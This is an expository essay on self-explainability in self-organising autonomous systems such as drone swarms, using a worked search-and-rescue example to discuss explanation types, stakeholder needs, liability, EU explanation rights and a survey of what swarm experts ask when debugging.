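# How self-organising autonomous systems can explain their decisions to stakeholders

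## What these systems are and what counts as explaining them

A self-organising autonomous system is a set of machines or programs whose overall structure or behaviour comes from their local interactions rather than from a central controller. Drone swarms, robot teams, the devices in a smart home and groups of software programs can work this way. Each component is an *agent*, meaning that it senses its surroundings, decides and acts for itself. People who operate these systems, build them, investigate their failures or live with their results want to know why a system did what it did, but the answer often can't be found in any single component.

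*Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) defines self-organisation as a process in which a system acquires and maintains structure by itself, without external control. The system can still receive data from outside. For example, a fleet of drones can organise itself while using an operator's weather report, but not if the operator tells each drone where to fly. Emergence is a separate concept, and a behaviour is *emergent* when it arises over time from the interactions of the parts and no part contains a representation of it. The paper adds that emergent behaviour can be explained because it is implicit in what the parts do, provided one studies them together and in their setting.

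A *self-adaptive* system changes its own configuration or behaviour while it runs, in response to its surroundings. A single machine or a system with a central controller can be self-adaptive. Engineers often build such systems as a loop that monitors, analyses, plans and executes.

Specialists disagree about what counts as a swarm. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) compare a flock of starlings with a light show in which hundreds of drones form the picture of a bird. They report that engineers tend to call both swarms because both show successful coordination, while biologists look at the process behind the pattern and reject the light show. The process matters for explanation because a scripted show has an author who chose the bird and can say why, whereas a flock has no author to ask. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot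 Swarms* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats emergent behaviour as a subset of collective behaviour.

### Ten drones choose a search area

Suppose ten drones are looking for a missing hiker and must agree to search one of two areas, north or east. Each drone backs one area, rates it with a noisy sensor, and broadcasts its choice to nearby drones, for longer if the rating is high. Occasionally it reads one message from a random neighbour. If the message names the other area, the drone drops its own choice and stops broadcasting. It then adopts the area named in the next message it reads.

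Suppose five drones start out favouring north, the better area, and five favour east, which is 0.82 times as good. North then accounts for about 55 per cent of the messages (5 out of 5 + 5 × 0.82). Two of the north drones read messages for east, which is not unusual, since 45 per cent of messages are for east, and they fall silent. Three drones are now broadcasting for north and five for east, so east has 58 per cent of the messages and the two silent drones will probably join it. If they do, seven drones will broadcast for east and three for north, and east's share will rise to 66 per cent. The fleet will then most likely search the worse area.

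An engineer can read out the reason stored in each of the ten drones, and all ten will be true. For example, one drone dropped north because a neighbour reported east, and another joined east because an east message arrived while it had no choice of its own. But these reasons don't explain to the hiker's family why the fleet searched east when north was better. The fleet chose east because two chance messages gave that direction a small early lead, and a rule that stops undecided drones from sending messages turned it into a large one. No drone had any record of how many drones favoured each direction, and nobody, including the designer, intended the fleet to choose east.

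The rule is real. Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, call it cross-inhibition, a mechanism inspired by house-hunting honeybees. They compared it with a simpler rule, under which a robot copies its neighbour's choice outright, using mathematical models, simulations and 24 experiments with 50 small physical robots that had to choose between two floor colours. When some of the robots' updates came from sources other than their neighbours' honest opinions, the copying rule often left the swarm deadlocked. Cross-inhibition still produced clear majorities over a wide range of conditions, but sometimes for the inferior option. Simulated swarms made this mistake less often with 200 robots than with 50. The setting is also realistic. *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (2026) describes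 drones that divide a search area into sectors and vote on whether a sighted target is genuine.

Zakir and colleagues also found that a moderate dose of outside influence can make cross-inhibition more accurate, because it removes the stable state in which the inferior option wins. A robot that occasionally ignores its neighbours looks faulty when examined alone, but it may have helped the swarm choose well. They also found that three disturbances (stubborn robots, tampered messages, and robots that act on their own sensing instead of their neighbours' reports) have mathematically equivalent effects on the overall balance of opinion. An investigator who has only the overall pattern would therefore struggle to tell sabotage from a stuck robot, and needs the individual robots' records as well.

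Human organisations have the same gap. In *Perspectives on the Explanation of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues give the example of productivity falling after operators postpone a task and a manager follows a new procedure. Each has a local purpose, and none of them intends the decline. They conclude that explaining a collective takes more than explaining its members one at a time.

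People nevertheless tend to look for an intention. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, reports experiments in which participants explained why a group had come to a shop. They mostly cited circumstances, such as a sale, when the shoppers were unrelated, and a shared wish when they were a group of friends. A coordinated fleet of drones looks more like the friends, so an onlooker will probably assume a plan, although there was none in the example.

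### What an explanation is, and what it is not

Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question that gives some information about the causes of an event. The word covers finding and selecting the causes, the resulting answer, and the exchange in which one party gives that answer to another. In their review of the field, *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) are more exact, requiring an explanation of behaviour to include the important features of the situation, at least one reason, and the steps of the behaviour itself. "The fleet settled on east because two drones dropped north early, which left east with most of the messages" meets this condition, but "Because of the messages" does not.

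A log is not an explanation in this sense. If each of the ten drones reads a message every ten seconds, a ten-minute search produces 600 entries, and the reader has to find the two that mattered. Miller argues that even a correct chain of causes, extracted and shown on a screen, is only what he calls causal attribution, because most lay users could not interpret it.

A transparent model is also not enough to explain a decision. The drones' rule can be stated in a few sentences, but someone who knows it by heart still cannot say why the drones chose east that afternoon. Beyer and colleagues class this kind of transparency as interpretability, a passive property that leaves the user to work out the explanation.

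Rankings of input features are the most common product of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable. A widely used method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for one output among the inputs. For a single drone, it might attribute most of a decision to a neighbour's message and little to the battery level. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that most such methods measure association relative to a chosen reference, and that they show causes only under assumptions researchers rarely state. These methods also explain only the behaviour of individual agents. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) uses SHAP to relate what one agent observes to what it does and checks the result by removing inputs, but has to treat the step from individual action to swarm pattern as a separate problem.

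Beyer and colleagues therefore don't count logs and feature rankings as explanations. Their definition is stricter than ordinary usage, which varies. Miller, for example, treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing. A developer may learn all she needs from a good log, but the strict definition is useful here because it shows who has to interpret the logs and rankings, which takes a lot of work in a self-organising system.

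The rest of this discussion relies on Beyer and colleagues' definition of *self-explainability* as "the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime", meaning while the system is operating. The part of the system that does this is the *explanation facility*. It can be inside the agents or in a separate component that watches them, as long as that component is counted as part of the system. Miller argues that an explanation facility should have its own *explanation model*, used only for explaining and simpler than the machinery that makes the decisions.

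The definition does not require an explanation to be true. Miller notes that an explainer who wants to win trust may do better with a convincing account than with the true cause. We therefore also need the term *soundness*, which means how truthfully an explanation reflects what happened inside the system. A simplified explanation model may be less sound because it can diverge from the system it describes.

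### Which question, and when

A *local* explanation covers one decision or event, such as the choice of east on a given afternoon, while a *global* explanation covers how the system works in general. A global explanation of the drones would be that their rule produces quick, united decisions and occasionally picks the worse area. Beyer and colleagues treat self-explainability as local, with global knowledge as useful background.

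Beyer and colleagues also distinguish explanations by timing. A *real-time* explanation accompanies the behaviour, so an operator could learn that the fleet is tipping towards east in time to redirect it. A *post-action* explanation follows after a short delay. A *forensic* explanation comes from a later investigation of a failure that took long analysis to understand. They count all three as runtime explanations, which is a loose use of the word. Forensic explanations also have to be planned for in advance. The robots that Zakir and colleagues used store information about only one option at a time, so they keep no record of how the swarm reached its decision.

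Most why-questions carry a hidden comparison. Someone who asks why the fleet searched east usually means east rather than north, and the answer should give the difference between the two. This is a *contrastive explanation*. Philosophers call the thing that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. Foils vary in kind:

- Why did the fleet choose east rather than north?
- Why did drone 4 switch while drone 7 did not?
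- Why did the fleet agree within minutes yesterday and split today?

Each needs a different answer, and the person asking often doesn't state the foil. According to Miller's survey, a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one because the explainer can leave out the causes that the fact and the foil share. He also warns that putting two full explanations side by side does not make a contrastive one. Some philosophers deny that all why-questions are contrastive, and hold that people driven by curiosity want the whole causal story. For a swarm, the contrast can be hard to supply even when the foil is clear, since the two histories may differ only in which agent happened to read which other agent's message.

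### From the system to a person

Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2021), in *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI*, divide explaining into three phases. *Generation* is deciding what to explain and working out the content. *Communication* is choosing the form, such as text, a picture or a simulation, and the means of delivery. *Reception* is the person's processing and understanding of the explanation. An explanation can fail in any of these phases. For example, the facility may correctly identify the two early switches but present them as a table of message codes to an operator who has only half a minute to spare. Mualla and colleagues judged that research on reception at the time lacked studies with human users in realistic settings.

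The more complete an explanation is, the less comprehensible it generally becomes. A complete account of the drones' choice consists of the 600 entries and the rule, while a sentence about two early switches is easy to understand but omits nearly everything. Beyer and colleagues hold that all explanations are in a sense wrong, because they help by simplifying, but that an explanation that omits the essence of the event leaves its audience no wiser. The right balance depends on the recipient. The sentence may be enough for an operator, but a developer who suspects a fault in the radio needs the entries.

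Several of the systems in later sections generate their explanations from *belief-desire-intention* agents, a software design based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning. Beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings, which may be out of date. Desires are the states of affairs it might try to bring about, and they can conflict. Intentions are the ones it has committed to bringing about. A drone of this kind might believe that sector 5 is unsearched and that its battery is at 40 per cent, desire both to find the hiker and to get home, and intend to search sector 5 first. The design suits explanation because people account for each other's actions in the same terms, so the stored reasons need little translation. Its limit, as the ten drones showed, is that the reasons belong to one agent. Yan and colleagues suggest describing a whole organisation in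 terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Such a description could be easy to read, but it would be unsound wherever nothing in the system corresponds to the intention.

*Situational awareness*, a term from the study of people working with machines, is a person's grasp of what is happening, why, and what is likely to happen next. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) sets out the usual definition, which Endsley gave in 1995. It has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their state into the near future. A map with ten moving dots gives an operator the first level. An operator who also knows that the fleet is tipping towards east, and why, has the second and some of the third.

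*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it from aviation, the monitoring of automated tasks and medical diagnosis. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The researchers had simulated the AI, so the figures show how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, not how any real product performs. The review also raises the concern that fluent, assured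 language may strengthen the bias by conveying more confidence than the output deserves, though the studies it found had not tested this directly. Unsound explanations in natural language carry that risk.

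## Why explanation should be built in, and for whom

There are at least five arguments for giving a self-organising system an explanation facility. Each is based on a different person's need, and a facility that meets one need may not meet another.

### The arguments for a facility

Developers need explanations because emergent behaviour surprises them. *Towards Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems Assumptions* makes this case for self-adaptive systems, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Sooner or later such a system surprises its developers, who have to work out why during testing and maintenance. The argument also assumes that they can't find the cause from the design alone, as they couldn't with the ten drones. They need to know the cause because two chance messages, a stuck drone and a tampered radio would each call for a different response. The case that they need a facility to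 present the cause is weaker, because they have time and expertise and may manage with good records and a simulator.

An operator who can override the fleet has less time. She has to judge whether it is about to go wrong, and she often can't tell by watching, since a drone that ignores its neighbours may be broken or may be helping the fleet to choose well. An explanation would help her if she had time to read it and act on it. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, a review from the University of York, doubt that explanations given during a decision would be useful to drivers of automated cars. An explanation before a handover is more promising. Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, give the example of a car that explains an unfamiliar situation before it returns control to the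 driver. A later section describes experiments on this question with drone operators.

Companies have a commercial reason to build in explanation, because people abandon machines they can't understand. In *2.8 Explainability*, a guide to explanation in automated vehicles, Omeiza and Kunze argue that trust breaks down when a system fails often without adequate explanation, and that it is hard to regain. They report a study in which groups of participants received different kinds of explanation for a car's behaviour. Only the group told why the car did one thing and not another made more positive comments about trust afterwards. The other groups were given plain causes, what-if answers or bare descriptions of the car's actions.

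Explaining doesn't reliably increase trust, and more trust isn't always desirable. A fleet that often picks the worse area deserves less trust. McDermid and colleagues warn that people come to trust a system without justification when someone overstates the rigour of an interpretation of it.

When a system causes harm, investigators want to prevent it from happening again and courts have to decide who pays. Both need facts that may exist only in the system's records, such as what each vehicle detected and which messages it received. The explanation they receive has to be true and withstand questions from a party who stands to lose money.

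People affected by a decision may also want to contest it. According to the *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025), people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. A courier who gets no work from an automated dispatch system can hardly argue that the system was wrong until she learns what it took into account. This argument applies equally to predictable and surprising systems, but only where someone is entitled to challenge the result.

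The debugging and responsibility arguments are the strongest for self-organising systems in particular. In both, people need help because they can't work out the behaviour of the whole system from its parts. The other three arguments would apply almost unchanged to a single machine.

### Why it is hard to add later

Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues show in *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?* how a correct explanation can be useless when information is spread over several agents. Their example is a cash machine made of two programs. One deals with the customer and pays out the money, and the other converts the typed amount into a number. If a customer types "one hundred", the conversion fails, and the converting program can report only that it found a letter at the start of the text. That is true, but the program has no information about where the text came from or what the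 number was for. The program that deals with the customer has this context and could ask for the amount in digits, but only if the designer has given the converting program a way to report the failure to it.

Two programs need only one channel between them, but ten drones form 45 pairs and a swarm of 50 robots forms 1,225. The message needed to explain a decision may have passed between any of these pairs.

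A drone also overwrites its record of which area it favours when it changes its choice, but to explain the choice of east, an engineer needs to know which area each drone favoured when it read a particular message. Even complete records are of limited use without a common clock. If one drone's clock runs fifteen seconds ahead of another's, and each drone reads a message every ten seconds, the records may show an effect before its cause. Data from the run-up to an accident has to be recorded at the time. Omeiza and Kunze quote a recommendation by the UK's National Physical Laboratory that automated vehicles should store key data from this period, as well as from the accident and its aftermath.

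Adding explanation late can change the behaviour it is meant to explain. The balance of the drones' opinions decides where the fleet goes. If the drones start sending their records over the radio channel that carries those opinions, fewer opinions may get through, and the fleet could go somewhere else. The developer would then have to repeat the tests.

How hard it is to add explanation to a system depends on the system's design. A self-adaptive system with a central planning loop passes every decision through one place, where an engineer can fairly easily attach a recorder. The argument for building explanation in from the start is strongest for systems that have no such place. This argument is based on how these systems work, and no measured comparison of early and late additions supports it.

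### Who asks, and for what purpose

McDermid and colleagues list eight groups who may want an explanation and six purposes it may serve: clarity, compliance with rules, confidence in an output, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. The table below matches groups to purposes as they do, and adds example questions about the ten drones.

| Who asks | Purposes | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
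| Regulator | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | How often does a fleet pick the worse area? |
| Company that supplies the system | Confidence, compliance, continual improvement | Before deployment | Would a larger fleet make fewer mistakes? |
| Expert user, such as a remote pilot | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | During the decision | Why is the fleet turning east? |
| End user, such as a rescuer on foot | Consent and control, challenge | During the decision | Should I follow the drones? |
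| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, continual improvement | After the incident | Which events tipped the fleet towards east? |
| Affected person | Challenge | During the decision or afterwards | Why did nobody search north? |

The remaining groups are lawyers and courts, who determine liability, and insurers, who may impose stricter safety standards than the regulator. Omeiza and Kunze add developers and repair technicians, as well as pedestrians and cyclists, who have to deal with an automated vehicle without choosing to use one. McDermid and colleagues based their purposes for explanation on experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to confirm the matching.

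Regulators and suppliers mostly need global explanations before the system runs, whereas affected people need local ones, and investigators need both. Explaining single events at runtime will therefore do little for a regulator, who depends on tests and design documents. The scheme also assumes that one company vouches for the whole system. If cars from four manufacturers negotiate who crosses a junction first, each manufacturer can vouch only for its own cars, not for the joint result.

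The technical standard IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, divides people in a similar way. Buiten and colleagues list its groups as users, the public and bystanders, certification bodies and auditors, incident investigators, and advisers in litigation or administrative proceedings. The standard grades transparency separately for each group, on a scale from 0 (none) to 5. A fleet that records everything but gives no information to the people below it could therefore score well for investigators and badly for bystanders. For litigation, the standard also calls for documents about the development process, such as audit trails and risk assessments.

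### What a court has to establish

Buiten and colleagues, a lawyer and two computer scientists, set out what courts need when someone claims compensation for harm. The injured party generally has to prove that the product was defective, if the claim is against the producer, or that the user was at fault, if it is against the user, and that this defect or fault caused the harm. Procedural rules can lighten that burden.

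Suppose the hiker dies and the family sues the drones' manufacturer. No sensor failed and every drone followed its rule, so any defect must lie in the rule or in its use with such a small fleet. The court would want to know how often fleets of ten choose the worse area. Buiten and colleagues include overall failure rates among the facts a court may need.

Causation is harder to prove. The family has to show that without the defect the fleet would have searched north in time. An expert could simulate the decision many times with a safer rule, but chance affects each run, so the result would be a probability. If the fleet goes north in, say, 80 per cent of runs under the safer rule and 60 per cent under the original, the original rule raised the risk, but it remains uncertain whether it changed the outcome that afternoon. Buiten and colleagues see value in such counterfactual methods for courts,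 but only if researchers can make them distinguish causation from correlation.

The family could also sue the operator. The court may then need what Buiten and colleagues call second-order explanations, which are evidence of the explanations the user received before and during operation. An operator who saw a warning that the fleet was tipping towards the worse area has a weaker defence than one who saw only ten moving dots. An explanation facility therefore has to record its own output.

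Buiten and colleagues suggest that a court can sometimes decide a case without knowing exactly what happened, based on whether the producer tested the system for its environment and marketed it responsibly. They also reject the defence that nobody can know why an AI system acted as it did, and want producers to explain how they dealt with its unpredictability.

### What EU law requires

Two EU laws give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The older is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises the relevant provisions in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Article 22 gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information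 about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explained what such information must include. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the firm had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of their data it had used and how. It suggested the firm could explain how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. If the firm believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests involved.

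The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement of soundness, which a plausible but untrue account would not meet.

The GDPR may change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments agreed their position on a set of amendments in October 2026 and will now negotiate the final text. The campaign network EDRi noted in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise draft had dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. The existing rules apply in the meantime.

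The newer right is in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the current text in *Article 86*. The right applies when a deployer (an organisation using an AI system) bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also applies when a person makes the final decision.

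Article 86 is narrow in scope, however. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of Annex III fields. Article 86 excludes the Annex's critical infrastructure category, which would probably include self-organising control of road traffic or electricity supply. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, published an argument that these restrictions may limit the article's practical effect.

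It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect in practice. The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, and the FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that an amending regulation in July left this date unchanged. Article 86 has no later date of its own, so it formally applies now. But the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postpones the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and most duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. It also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before then, unless the design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Together, these provisions leave Article 86 with little to apply to before December 2027, though a court could read them differently.

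### Many agents, one affected person

Both rights are framed around one decision about one person. To test whether they cover a collective decision, suppose a delivery company gives each of its 200 couriers a software agent that bids for jobs on the courier's behalf. No central program assigns the work. One courier gets almost no jobs for a month and asks why.

She has a good argument under the GDPR. The company uses her data, no human takes part, and losing a month's income is a significant effect. The law does not obviously distinguish between a result produced by one program and a result produced by 200. The Court has also interpreted "decision" broadly enough that an output can count as one even if someone else takes the final step. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, as Arthur Cox recounts, it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when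 deciding about a contract.

It is harder to say what the company would have to tell her. Her result for the month came from thousands of small auctions, and losing any one of them hardly mattered, so the company could argue that it made no significant decision. The result also depended on 199 other people's bids. The Court's procedure for protected data covers this, but an authority would have to examine many people's bids to answer her question. Telling the courier how different data would have changed her result may not help, because no change to her own data might have made a difference as long as three couriers nearby kept bidding slightly less.

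Article 86 suits a collective better in one respect, because the company could describe the role of all 200 agents as a single system. But it covers only decisions "taken by the deployer", and a company that simply lets the auctions run may claim it took none. A court might well reject that claim, because accepting it would reward companies for removing people from the process.

Neither right covers the drones' choice of east, which concerned a place and used no data about the hiker's family. Nor would they usually cover a convoy's choice of route or the way warehouse robots divide up their work. If several companies own the agents, it is unclear which of them must provide the explanation. A duty of this kind works best when one organisation runs the collective and the result affects an identifiable person. In other cases, the pressure to explain has to come from liability claims, safety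 regulation and the engineers' own needs.

### Objections

Explanation takes computation and attention. For example, an investigator might ask how much each agent contributed to a collective decision. Calculating the formula behind SHAP exactly requires the result for every possible subset of contributors, and McDermid and colleagues note that this work grows exponentially. Ten drones have 1,024 subsets, while 50 robots have about a quadrillion. Approximations need much less computation, but even a fast method took one to two minutes to produce the rankings for two medical models on a modest computer. An operator with half a minute to spare can't wait for that, and reading the result would take her attention away from the fleet.

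These drawbacks apply to a facility that explains everything as it happens. They apply much less to one that records events during the flight and has a computer on the ground analyse them when someone asks. Buiten and colleagues describe systems that monitor their own behaviour and explain only what is unexpected. That would also require less attention, but it is harder to do for emergent behaviour, because the developer has to define "unexpected" for behaviour that nobody specified.

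Testing or certification might protect people better than explanation. A regulator who knows that a fleet picks the better area in 95 of 100 realistic trials can decide, without any explanation, whether to permit it. But similar test results can hide important differences. McDermid and colleagues compare two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. One was right in 86.5 per cent of cases and the other in 87.1 per cent. A ranking of their inputs showed that the slightly more accurate network gave more weight to age and gender, while the other gave almost no weight to either and relied more on factors a clinician would consider.

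This example supports explanation as a part of certification. It gives less support to a runtime facility, because analysts produced the rankings separately and each network was a single model. The better argument for a runtime facility is that nobody can test every situation a collective may meet. Each of ten drones can favour north, favour east or be undecided, which gives 59,049 combinations before a tester varies the wind, the terrain or the order of messages. Where failures are rare and do little harm, a failure rate may be enough. After a serious accident, people also need to know what caused that particular failure.

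Baldoni and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that people confuse explainability with accountability. They describe accountability as a relationship in which one party may legitimately demand an account of some process and another is obliged to give it. The party giving the account must control the process and be aware of the situation. An explanation can exist without this relationship. The hiker's family could read a flawless explanation of the choice of east and still find nobody obliged to answer for it or change the rule. McDermid and colleagues add that explanation methods describe how a system reached an output but do not justify it. The people who chose the data and the design must justify it.

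Baldoni and colleagues want designers to specify which agent must report what to which other agent, so that news of a failure reaches an agent that can deal with it. The same reports would also give an explanation facility the information it needs. But the proposal suits systems with assigned goals and roles better than it suits the ten drones. No drone controlled the fleet's choice, so none could give an account of it. A recorder that collected every message would have the information to explain the choice but no control over it. The manufacturer chose the rule and the operator could have overridden the fleet, so they are the ones who can be held to account, and they would need the recorder's explanation to account for the choice.

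## What people ask about a collective decision

Researchers have rarely asked people what they want to know about a swarm's decisions. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, asked 26 swarm experts in an online questionnaire. They recruited through two British mailing lists, one on multi-agent systems and one on trustworthy autonomous systems. Thirty-two people opened the questionnaire, but the researchers excluded four with less than a year's experience and two who didn't finish. The remaining 26 were 12 researchers, two lecturers, six doctoral students and six people working in industry. Sixteen of them had one to five years of experience.

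The experts read about a hurricane that has left some residents of a settlement caught in debris. A swarm of drones has to locate the survivors, assess their condition and advise where to send ground rescue vehicles. The experts then saw two failures, one in which the swarm suddenly stops on the way to its destination and one in which it searches the area but misses some of the casualties. They suggested why each had happened and listed the questions they would ask to debug it. Naiseh sorted the replies into six categories.

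| Category | Times offered as an explanation | Times raised as a debugging question | Example question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | "What is the agreement percentage between agents?" |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | "Is it a collision-free route?" |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | "What is the synchronisation status between swarm agents?" |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | "What is the limitation of the swarm sensors?" |
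| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | "What if cluster c1 were to do task t1 rather than task t2?" |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | "How is the swarm size selected?" |

The numbers count how often each category came up, not how many experts raised it. Communication and hardware together account for 35 of the 100 explanations but only 11 of the 57 questions. If developers built an explanation facility only around the questions people ask, it could miss radio and sensor faults, which the experts often suspected.

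### How many robots agreed?

Agreement within the swarm was the most common topic. One expert asked how many robots had detected the casualties, and another asked which features of a casualty the robots agreed on. These questions have no counterpart for a single agent, which has no other agents to agree with. One could ask how confident it is, but confidence is the agent's estimate of its own reliability, while agreement is a fact about many agents that possibly none of them has access to. A robot with several sensors comes closer, since one can ask how many of them detected a casualty. But that robot has a component that combines the readings, so the count already exists in one place, whereas in a swarm something has to collect it.

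A correct count of how many agents agreed can still mislead. Once the ten drones in the earlier example have all settled on east, the true answer to "how many agreed?" is ten out of ten, but five of them joined because of messages from other drones, and no drone held ratings of both areas at once. An operator given only the count would probably take it as strong evidence that east is the better area. Ten robots that each recognise a casualty with their own camera provide much better evidence than one robot that recognises it and nine that copy the result. A useful answer must therefore include how many agents relied on their own sensing.

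The experts were also interested in how agreement develops. One wanted to know whether the swarm had a dominant decision, how dominant it was and how opinion would evolve. An operator would need this information to redirect the swarm before it settles on a decision.

People who work with teams of language-model agents have similar concerns. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at a multinational organisation, most of them developers. One asked how much credit each agent should get for a task. Another imagined five interacting agents, only two of which changed the result while the rest "were just checking around". This suggests that interest in who contributed to a joint result isn't limited to drones or the hurricane scenario.

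### Routes, tasks and things that didn't happen

Many of the questions about routes and tasks were contrastive. One expert asked why the swarm had followed this route and not another, and one asked why one cluster of robots was better than another for a given task. Answering the what-if question in the table requires a model of the swarm that the facility can run forward, because a record of events does not show what would have happened under a different allocation.

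Both failures in the survey were omissions, since the swarm did not keep moving and did not find everyone. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) treats both action and inaction, past and future, as things to explain. For example, an operator might ask what will prevent a robot from entering a room. Inaction is hard to explain from a log, since no entry records a casualty that every drone overlooked, so the facility also needs a statement of what the swarm should have done.

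The experts gave different explanations for the sudden stop. One thought the drones were charging their batteries as planned, another that they were avoiding obstacles, and a third that the faster drones were waiting for the slower ones. In all three cases the swarm is working normally and the operator should leave it alone. But if the drones have stopped because they lost contact with each other, she may have to intervene. The experts had no data from the swarm, so they were guessing, and an explanation facility would have to show the operator which guess was right.

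### How far to trust the survey

The experts answered on behalf of operators. They know how swarms work and are used to debugging them, so they probably asked more about algorithms than a rescue coordinator would. Naiseh and colleagues acknowledge that the results reflect only experts' views and recommend follow-up studies with other stakeholders.

The frequencies are also less exact than they look. One author coded the replies, and although the team discussed the categories repeatedly, the paper reports no independent second coding. Some categories overlap: limited communication between agents counts as communication, a question about bandwidth counts as hardware, and an explanation that each robot has few communication links counts as architecture. The choice of failures probably affected the ranking too. A swarm that stops on its way somewhere prompts questions about its route, while one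 that misses casualties prompts questions about what the robots detected. If a scenario had involved two groups of drones competing for a charging station, scheduling might have ranked first.

Evidence from ordinary software supports this caution. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026), participants read twelve written descriptions of how people use software and noted where they would want an explanation. The number and types of needs differed substantially between systems. The six categories are therefore a good checklist for a new system, but developers shouldn't use the frequencies to decide what to build first. The study also suggests that developers can ask about explanation needs before they have a prototype.

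### Why the answers are hard to give

Naiseh and colleagues also asked the experts what makes it difficult to produce explanations for swarms. One expert warned that reading an explanation in an emergency might distract the operator and delay her reaction.

Explanations also become more complex as the swarm grows. One expert expected an "extreme cost" at 100 robots, and another thought that irrelevant information increases exponentially with the number of agents. Exact calculations of how much each agent contributed do grow exponentially, but some kinds of information grow more slowly. Going from ten drones to a hundred produces about ten times as many log entries and raises the number of pairs that might exchange messages from 45 to 4,950. The experts wanted tools that summarise the agents' explanations, and a later section describes an experiment with filtered explanations from drones.

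The hardest problem is making explanations sound, because an explanation of a swarm depends on reports from its members, and some of these will be missing or out of date. One expert pointed out that limited bandwidth, the size of the swarm and the environment all make perfect communication unlikely. Another wanted the software to measure the soundness of an explanation before showing it to anyone. The software can't measure soundness directly, because it would need the true state of the swarm, but it can measure how many drones have reported and how recently.

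One expert suggested withholding explanations that don't match the swarm's current state. This would protect the operator from acting on a false account, but it could leave her without an explanation when communication breaks down, which may be when she most needs one. Showing the gaps in the information may be better. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a literature review on drone swarms in disaster response, recommends that displays show conflicting data and the limits of the system's confidence instead of merging them into one score. For example, an operator could learn that the explanation rests on reports from seven of ten drones, the oldest of them 40 seconds old. She would then have to spend time judging whether that was good enough.

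*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) proposes a much stricter standard, under which information counts as an explanation only if it is provably correct and measurably helps the recipient to understand. A swarm's explanations would often fail this test. Even with a perfect model of the drones' rule, the facility would give a false explanation if it used positions that were a minute old. Leue and colleagues concede that completely correct models of a system's surroundings are a problem. Requiring an explanation to state what information it is based on seems more realistic for swarms.

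### Different roles want different depth

The swarm survey treated "the operator" as one kind of person. In *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) looked at how needs differ between roles in a factory. They studied the plastics manufacturer REHAU, which was planning a software agent to recommend machine settings. The agent could be used in extrusion, where a machine melts plastic and presses it into shape at a pressure that depends on eight adjustable settings. The researchers proposed a learning classifier system, a form of machine learning that produces if-then rules.

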